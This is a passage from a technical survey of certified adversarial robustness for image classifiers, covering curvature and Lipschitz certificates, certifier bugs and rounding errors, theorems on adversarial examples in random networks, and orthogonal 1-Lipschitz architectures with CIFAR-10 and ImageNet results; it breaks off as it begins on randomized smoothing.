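On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the advantage in certified accuracy was only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

The size of the sample behind these figures is unclear. Singla and Feizi report computing certificates for 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. But 69.79% of 150 is not a whole number, so at least some of the certified accuracies must come from another sample. With 150 images, a figure near 70% would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. That is small compared with the two-layer network's lead on MNIST, but not compared with the smallest lead on Fashion-MNIST.

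At a radius of 0.5, sigmoid networks trained without the penalty had a certified accuracy of 54.17% with two layers and zero with three or four. A penalty weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy to 83.53% with two layers, 88.33% with three and 89.61% with four, and reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The loose curvature bound, rather than the networks, caused most of the collapse. Singla and Feizi certified the same networks with CROWN, which propagates linear limits on each neuron through the network and needs no curvature bound.

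| Layers, no penalty | Mean radius from curvature | Mean radius from CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 |

CROWN certified a mean radius of 0.195 for the four-layer network, so the curvature certificate's radius of 0.0045 reflects a loose bound rather than a fragile network. Curvature certificates therefore suit networks trained to have a small curvature bound. For an existing deep network, they can give a far smaller radius than a certificate that uses no second derivatives.

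### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on their own curvature bound. They compared these networks with ones trained by CRM, a 2023 method meant to produce large first-order radii, and with SLL, a network whose residual layers have Lipschitz constant 1 by construction. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are Euclidean lengths of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

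| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | Standard | 79.95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 dense layers | Standard | 61.89% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
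| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

With the first two architectures, the curvature penalty gave higher clean and certified accuracy than CRM. Adding the penalty to SLL lowered clean accuracy by 4 points but raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest, so whether the penalty was worthwhile depends on the size of the perturbations that matter.

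The comparison changes the training method and the certificate together, so it does not isolate the benefit of the second-order radius. Certifying each trained network with both radii would separate the gain due to the radius formula from the gain due to the smoother network.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The highest certified accuracy at 36/255 cited in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) is 78.1%, 26 points above the best figure in the table. The network that achieved it was trained for large first-order radii. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), first-order certification now extends to models with billions of parameters.

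### False certificates from faulty computation

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the program may underestimate L. This can happen when the power method stops early. The Jacobian of the small classifier has norm 4, but the power method, starting from the vector (1, 1), gives successive estimates of 3.54, 3.78 and 3.92. A certificate based on the first estimate would have a radius 13% too large.

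Curvature certificates can have the same error. Singla and Feizi, as well as Entesari and colleagues, propose estimating the norms in their bounds with the power method, and the bounds square some of these norms. If the estimates for three consecutive layers are each 1% too small, the square of their product is about 6% too small. In practice, enough iterations make the error tiny.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM and applies this step n times in total. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest grows relative to the others. The final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is never smaller than its spectral norm, so the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original M. For the small classifier, the bounds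 after zero to three steps are 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.00.

They also found three flaws in Leino and co-authors' 2021 certifier, which checks whether every score difference exceeds L times the desired radius.

The most damaging bug was in how the certifier rescaled vectors during the power method, which made L far too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the layer norms unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

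The second bug made the certifier approve any input for which all classes have equal scores, whatever the radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs of this kind for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third bug was rounding, which could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights into exactly zero.

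To exclude such errors, they wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language with a tool for checking programs against mathematical specifications. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic does not round. For an MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% that the unverified program certified. Attacks succeeded on enough of the remaining images to show that no valid certifier could have exceeded 97.46%. However, the radius in this test is less than a fifth of the 1.58 that Singla and Feizi used.

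On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%. Little of the gap to 78.1% comes from using the verified program, because the unverified one gave only 0.22 points more on the same network. Tobler and colleagues suggest that simple dense ReLU networks, the only type their certifier handles, may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this dataset.

### Rounding inside the network

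The verified certifier assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after each operation. Because of rounding, the outputs for two arbitrarily close inputs can differ by a fixed amount. The deployed network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, so increasing L by a safety factor does not make the certificate strictly valid.

Murray searched for false certificates from the verified program, using the three networks from its original evaluation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for these networks, the search found pairs of differently classified inputs within certified radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, it found no certified test image with a differently classified image nearby, so the problem was too small to matter in practice for these networks.

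An adversary who chooses the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found a differently classified image within the certified radius of 0.3. After similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray found 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

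Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound E on the effect of rounding. The condition for a certified radius r becomes

m > Lr + E,

where E covers rounding at x and at every other input in the ball. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that the search had found. It also computes the layer norms in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of tens of hours with exact fractions. A proof assistant has checked the theory, though not the Python program that implements it.

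On five of Murray's six benchmarks, accounting for rounding reduced certified accuracy by at most 3.6 points. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, which is large for CIFAR-10 images compared with the radius of 0.141. Comparing the network's output with a more precise 64-bit run tightened the bound and raised certified accuracy to 27.52%.

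The theory covers only activations that computers can evaluate without rounding, such as the ReLU. This excludes tanh and the sigmoid. Second-order certificates need smooth activations, so Murray's method cannot yet protect these certificates against rounding errors inside the network.

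## Slowly changing gradients as a help to the attacker

A curvature bound limits how quickly a steep slope can flatten out, so if the slope at x is steep enough, an adversarial example must lie nearby.

Let h again be the predicted class's score minus one competitor's, with value m and gradient length g at x. Take a straight step of length r against the gradient. The linear prediction falls by gr, and the true value can exceed the prediction by at most ½βr², so after the step h is at most

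m − gr + ½βr².

If g² is at least 2βm, this expression reaches zero at

r = (g − √(g² − 2βm))/β,

so the step must reach the decision boundary by that distance. For m = 1, g = 2 and β = 1, the distance is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The same numbers give a certified radius of √6 − 2, or about 0.45, against this competitor. The nearest point where the two classes tie is therefore between 0.45 and 0.59 away.

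If g² is smaller than 2βm, the expression never reaches zero. With m = 3, for example, its lowest value is 1, at a distance of 2, and h could start to rise again there. An adversarial example may still exist, but the inequality does not prove that it does. When g² is at least 2βm, the step reaches the boundary within a distance of 2m/g, twice the estimate based on the gradient alone.

Proving that an attack succeeds takes less information than proving a certificate, which has to cover every direction and every competing class. The proof for an attack needs only one competing class and a β that bounds the curvature along a single line.

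### Low curvature is not robustness

As β approaches zero, the attack radius and the certified radius both approach m/g. The distance to a linear classifier's boundary is therefore known exactly, but it can be small. For example, h(x) = 100x has no curvature, and at x = 0.01 its margin is 1 but the boundary is 0.01 away.

Curvature can move the boundary closer or farther away. A linear function with margin m = 3 and gradient magnitude g = 2 reaches zero at a distance of 1.5. The function 3 − 2x + ½x² has the same margin and gradient at x = 0 but never reaches zero, while 3 − 2x − ½x² reaches it at 1.16. Low curvature makes m/g a reliable estimate of the distance to the boundary, but a classifier is robust only if that estimate is also large.

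### Attack certificates on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues derived the attack radius above, which they call an attack certificate, and computed it for a six-layer dense network trained with their curvature penalty. The network classified 56.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The condition on g² held for 808 images, and 645 of these had an attack radius of at most 36/255, or about 0.14. The network can therefore classify at most 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74% of the images both correctly and robustly at that radius. Certified accuracy was 47.16%, so Entesari and colleagues concluded that the true share lies between these two figures.

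The paper's PGD attack already gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than the attack certificates do. Every PGD success is an actual adversarial example, so robust accuracy can be no higher than the network's 48.46% accuracy under PGD. PGD fooled the network on 773 of the images it had classified correctly, 128 more than the attack certificates cover. The true robust accuracy is between 47.16% and 48.46%, which leaves 130 images undecided.

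Entesari and colleagues argue that there is no need to attack an image that has an attack certificate. Skipping the attack saves little computation, because the certificate already specifies the perturbation, and running the network once on the perturbed image would confirm the misclassification without using β. The inequality is more useful for proving that whole families of networks are vulnerable.

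### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour in many dimensions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give a short Euclidean version of the argument. Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = b · x, and that the n inputs have a typical size of 1, so that x has length √n. If θ is the angle between b and x, then

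|f(x)| = ‖b‖ √n |cos θ|.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given x, with |cos θ| typically about 1/√n. The margin |f(x)| is then about ‖b‖. The gradient also has length ‖b‖, so the boundary is only about 1 away from x, which has length √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so a perturbation of about 1.8% of the image's length is enough to reach the boundary.

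Besides linearity, the argument needs a gradient that is almost perpendicular to the input, which follows here from the assumption that b is random. If b were instead at an angle of 60 degrees to x, the boundary would be half the input's length away.

The same formula holds for ReLU networks without biases. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses the fact that such a network satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore ‖x‖ |cos θ|, where θ is now the angle between x and ∇f(x).

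A rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the distribution of the data. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and both classes are common, most inputs lie close to the boundary, whatever the classifier. Montanari and Wu object that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, add that the most interesting tasks are those for which a robust classifier exists. Human vision suggests that recognizing images is such a task, so an explanation should involve the network as well as the data.

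### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random, and several theorems show that such networks behave much like random linear functions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, describe their theorem as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. They study

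f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

with N hidden neurons. Each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wᵢ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n, and x has length √n. The proof has three steps.

1. **The output is of order one.** Each wᵢ · x is a standard normal number. The N terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √N, and dividing by √N leaves a number of order one. For the ReLU its typical size is √½, about 0.71.
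2. **The gradient is bounded away from zero.** The gradient is (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) wᵢ. Each wᵢ has a length of about 1, and about half of the ReLUs are active, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.
3. **The gradient barely changes nearby.** In a fixed direction u, each neuron contributes a term proportional to (wᵢ · u)² to the second derivative. This is about 1/n, and the random signs again cause most of the sum to cancel. The worst direction is steeper by a factor of about √n, so the Hessian norm is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

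As n grows, β therefore shrinks while m and g stay the same size, so g² eventually exceeds 2βm. One gradient step of constant length then flips the sign of the output, even though the input has length √n.

ReLU networks have no finite β, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in their gradient by counting the neurons that switch on or off. For n = 3,072 and a fixed perturbation of length 1 perpendicular to x, a given neuron has only a 0.6% chance of switching. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover all perturbations at once. To do this, it requires a network width of at least a constant times n ln² n and well below exp(n^0.24).

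For the ReLU, the same direction works for every input. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network has a linear part whose gradient is proportional to Σ aᵢwᵢ. A step along this vector, with the appropriate sign, also flips the output.

Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random inputs on each of 100 random networks per setting. For networks with one hidden layer and n and N above 50, a gradient step flipped the output's sign every time. However, their search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. For a ReLU network, that is a length of about 14, twice the input's length at n = 50, so these flips are weak evidence that small perturbations are enough. The average step needed stayed roughly constant as n grew, which is stronger evidence.

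### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020. The most recent extension is *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026). In the table, n is the total number of inputs, and the distances leave out constant factors.

| Theorem | Random network | Main assumptions | Attack | Distance |
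|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Gradient flow | ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Width less than exponential in n; for ReLU, also more than n ln² n | One step | ‖x‖/√n |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step | ‖x‖/√n, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
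| Montanari and Wu | One hidden layer, general activation | Width grows with n, without an upper limit | One step | Slightly more than ‖x‖/√n |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Many positions; channels do not increase much between layers | One step | ‖x‖/√n, if most inputs are not close to zero |

Gradient flow follows the gradient continuously, as if taking infinitely many tiny steps, so Daniely and Schacham only had to show that the gradient stays large throughout a ball around x, even if its direction changes. In their networks, each layer has so many more inputs than outputs that the active neurons alone keep the gradient large.

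Montanari and Wu likewise do not require f to be nearly linear in every direction. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which let them remove the upper limit on width. They also prove a version of the result for networks with several hidden layers.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth of a random ReLU network grows fast enough with n (as a power of n), the network can be so close to constant that it has no adversarial examples. They do not know what happens at intermediate depths. Their theorem that adversarial examples exist also applies only to enormous networks. With ℓ hidden layers, the proof assumes that even the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ ln D)^{240ℓ} neurons, where D is the largest width and C an unspecified constant. For C = 1, ℓ = 1 and D = 1,000, this is more than 10²⁰⁰. For networks of realistic size, the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

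Convolutional layers are harder to analyse because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image, so their matrices contain much less randomness. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies. A convolution does not mix frequencies, so it acts on each one as a small random matrix, and standard methods can bound how much that matrix stretches its input.

The rest of their proof has the same three steps as before. With high probability, the output at x is at most a in absolute value, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. In the full theorem, a single step flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%.

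The theorem does not cover ordinary colour images. It requires every layer, including the input, to have a number of channels proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 32 by 32 pixel image, the proof's lower bound on the gradient requires more than 1,500 channels at every layer, while a colour image has three.

### What carries over to trained networks

Training could remove the vulnerability by shrinking the gradient or turning it towards the input. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that it cannot do so if the weights stay close to their initial values. Theorists often study this "lazy" regime because a very wide network can fit its training data with only tiny changes to each weight.

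Wang and colleagues consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer of N neurons and inputs of length 1. Each neuron's weight vector initially has length about √n, and training may move it by at most C₀/√N, where C₀ is a constant. Together, these movements can change the output by up to C₀, which can be enough to change a prediction. But the gradient starts with length about 0.71√n, and they prove that it remains of order √n. One gradient step of length proportional to 1/√n therefore still flips the prediction.

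The result holds for all weights in this range at once, so no training algorithm can help, not even adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, with high probability, an attacker can make the network misclassify at least 90% of them by adding perturbations of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying all hidden weights by the same positive number does not change any prediction, so the theorem also covers rescaled versions of these networks.

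In 2019, Gao and co-authors proved that adversarial training finds robust classifiers in very wide networks. Wang and colleagues say that this proof assumes a robust network exists in the lazy regime, and their own theorem suggests that the assumption is false.

The lazy regime is far from ordinary training. The theorem requires N to be at least n^2.4, which for MNIST images is about 8.8 million neurons. With C₀ = 1, each weight vector could move by only about 0.001% of its length. N must also be at most C₄ exp(n^0.24), where C₄ is another unspecified constant. If C₄ were 1, N could satisfy both limits only for inputs with about three million numbers or more. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that accuracy under attack rose when they let the weights move further. This suggests that part of the vulnerability is left over from the random initialization and that moving the weights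 further can remove it.

Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 theorem by Vardi and co-authors that covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify every training example correctly by the end of training. The theorem applies only to training sets of at most √n examples, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that limit is 55 images, while the training set has 50,000.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits and attacked 1,000 examples with gradient descent. They scaled every image to a length of √784 = 28, and most adversarial examples were a few units from the original image. This distance agrees with the predicted order of ‖x‖/√n, which is 1 here, even though the networks were trained and their hidden layers all had the same width.

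Random and trained networks could have adversarial examples at similar distances for different reasons. Dirksen and colleagues note that the key step in all these theorems, for both kinds of network, is to prove that the gradient at the input is large. A one-step attack also needs the gradient to stay similar along the step, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In a random network with a smooth activation, the distance g/β over which the gradient keeps its general direction is comparable to the length of the input, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding figure was about 0.003 for the loss of a trained ResNet-18 measured by Srinivas and colleagues. That figure uses the curvature in the most curved direction, so the loss could be closer to linear along the gradient.

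Adversarial training provides clearer evidence of nonlinearity. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step attacks resisted those attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to attacks with several steps. If the loss had been nearly linear within the permitted ball, one step would have raised it almost as much as several steps could. The gradient in these networks must therefore change substantially within the ball.

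## Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant

A good bound on L is hard to compute for a finished network, so some designers choose layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and dividing the margin by √2 gives a certified radius, which takes only one run of the network to compute.

Any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant L can be rescaled to have a constant of 1 by dividing all its scores by L, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Fixing the constant at 1 prevents training from enlarging the margin by simply scaling up the scores. Brau and colleagues compare two networks at a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

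An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector. The product of the layers' norms is usually a loose bound because the directions that different layers stretch most are misaligned. Orthogonal layers avoid this source of looseness because they stretch no direction more than any other.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal

*Parseval Networks* adds a penalty to the loss,

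(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. With β and the learning rate both ½, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value s of W into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, successive steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice, only a few such steps are affordable after each weight update, and the gradient of the classification loss keeps pulling W away from orthogonality. The layer norms end up close to 1, with no guarantee that they are at most 1. If each of 20 layers had a norm of 1.05, their product would be 2.65.

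A parameterization makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses an orthogonal matrix computed from it. Let S = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. The Cayley transform is

W = (I + ½S)(I − ½S)⁻¹.

The two factors I + ½S and I − ½S are transposes of each other and commute, so the factors in WᵀW cancel to I. For example, if S has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. The matrix exponential I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + … is also orthogonal, and for the same S it rotates by one radian, or 57 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a rotation by 180 degrees in two dimensions.

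Convolutions need an additional step, because making each small filter matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. After a Fourier transform, the parameterization can instead make the convolution's matrix for each spatial frequency orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use this approach in a network called BRONet, with the formula

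W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. A single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric, but V can have few columns, which saves memory and time. The formula also avoids iterative approximation. Lai and colleagues report that an earlier method, LOT, could lose orthogonality when its iteration was applied to badly conditioned weights. This would invalidate any certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1.

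The third approach changes the optimizer. The weights start out orthogonal, and every update keeps them so. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the update is

W ← W exp(−α(WᵀG − GᵀW)/2),

where α is the learning rate. The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. For example, let W = I, α = 0.01 and let G have rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). An ordinary gradient step would stretch one direction by 2% and shrink another by 2%. The update above leaves out the stretching and rotates by 0.01 radians.

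*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for networks with billions of parameters. Large networks train with small learning rates, so the exponent is usually tiny and the first three terms of the exponential series are accurate enough. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimizer replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

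This update works only for matrices, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It mixes information between positions by shifting some channels by one pixel, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions of one channel in which the image wraps around at its edges. They claim that such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false for filters as wide as the image. For example, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves all lengths on a row of four pixels. The conclusion is correct for filters up to about half the width of the image, which covers the usual 3 by 3 filters.

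Shifting a quarter of the channels, a sixteenth in each of four directions, gave a clean accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% without shifts and 79.0% with all channels shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about the features' original positions.

### Activation functions that preserve the gradient

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of a gradient during backpropagation, but the ReLU does not, because it sets the gradient to zero at every inactive neuron. If each layer removes half of the squared length, 3% of the length remains after ten layers. The network's actual slope is then far below the permitted maximum of 1, and its margins are smaller than they could be.

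Limiting each layer's weights to norm 1 can restrict what a ReLU network represents. Without this limit, a network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), each of norm √2. Scaling both weight vectors down to norm 1 leaves ½|x|.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, so it only reorders the entries of the gradient. With groups of two, a GroupSort network can represent |x| exactly. The first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights (1/√2, −1/√2) turn this into |x|. The weight vector in each layer has norm 1. LipNeXt uses a simpler activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves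 the rest unchanged.

Anil and co-authors also proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof measures weights in the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses Euclidean distances between inputs, but one of its norms for a weight matrix is the length of the longest row, and limiting that norm is a weaker restriction than limiting the spectral norm. For example, a matrix with four identical rows of length 1 satisfies a row-length limit of 1 but has a spectral norm of 2.

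These results suggested that ReLU was unsuitable for 1-Lipschitz networks. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that a residual connection removes the problem. Their layers have the form

x − τWᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of τWᵀDW lie between 0 and 2, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer sorts the pair (x₁, x₂) with the larger value first, as GroupSort does.

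Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so networks with sorting layers can represent all of them. Such functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set. The first theorem of Murari and colleagues allows unlimited width and puts no separate limit on the norm of the first linear map. Networks in practice usually restrict that map to norm 1, so the theorem does not cover them. The second theorem adds constrained linear maps between the residual layers and needs a width of only n + 3 for n inputs. Both theorems are for a single output, and an extension to several outputs allows networks whose Lipschitz constant exceeds 1. The extension therefore does not settle whether networks with a constant of at most 1 can approximate a classifier's full score vector. The theorems also do not establish that training finds the right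 weights.

### Training for a large margin

If the score vector is 1-Lipschitz, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, does not target a specific margin. One remedy is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so that the original score must exceed every other score by at least the offset for the loss to be low. Suppose there are two classes and the loss divides scores by a temperature of 0.1. A margin of 0.1 gives a correct classification but is too small for the certificate. An offset of 0.20 raises the loss at that margin from 0.31 to 1.31 and makes its slope 2.7 times as steep, so training does more to increase the margin.

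Rewarding the margin without limit encourages the network to enlarge margins that are already big enough, which is a drawback because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge all margins at once. The loss that Lai and colleagues use for BRONet combines the offset with a factor (1 − p)^b, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and b is a positive setting. The factor approaches zero for examples with large margins, leaving more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for margin and 0.284 with this loss.

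The new loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on ImageNet from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the larger BRONet's certified accuracy at the same radius from 43.0% to 42.5%, so the benefit depends on the dataset.

### Certified accuracy and extra data

The following results are for CIFAR-10, with Euclidean radii. The generated images come from a diffusion model and supplement the 50,000 training images.

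| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
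| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, a network from 2022, has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255, higher than that of any network in the table trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

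Extra data matters more than how the layers enforce their constraint. Lai and colleagues tested seven types of constrained layer in nearly the same architecture, with the same loss and generated data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the method with the lowest accuracy needed so much memory that its network had to be shallower. Adding four million generated images to an earlier network's training data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1% for that network, LiResNet.

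Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Four million generated images made LiResNet's training set 81 times larger, or more than six doublings. At that rate its certified accuracy would have risen by about 32 points, but it rose by 8. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the benefit of each doubling shrinks.

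On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

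At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with generated images, despite having about 23 times as many parameters, though its lead in clean accuracy is larger. LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter version and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, whose Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

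Accuracy under attack is still much higher than certified accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 84.86% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 128/255, while the best certified accuracy in the table at the smaller radius of 108/255 is 55.8%. Stronger attacks could lower the accuracy under attack and tighter bounds could raise the certified accuracy, so the gap does not measure how much less robust the 1-Lipschitz networks are.

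Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10, but this is for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, so it is not comparable with the Euclidean figures above. Bartoldson and co-authors obtained it in 2024 by training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They extrapolated that reaching their predicted ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

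### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often.

Let f(x) be 1 if the network predicts a given class at x and 0 otherwise. The smoothed probability is

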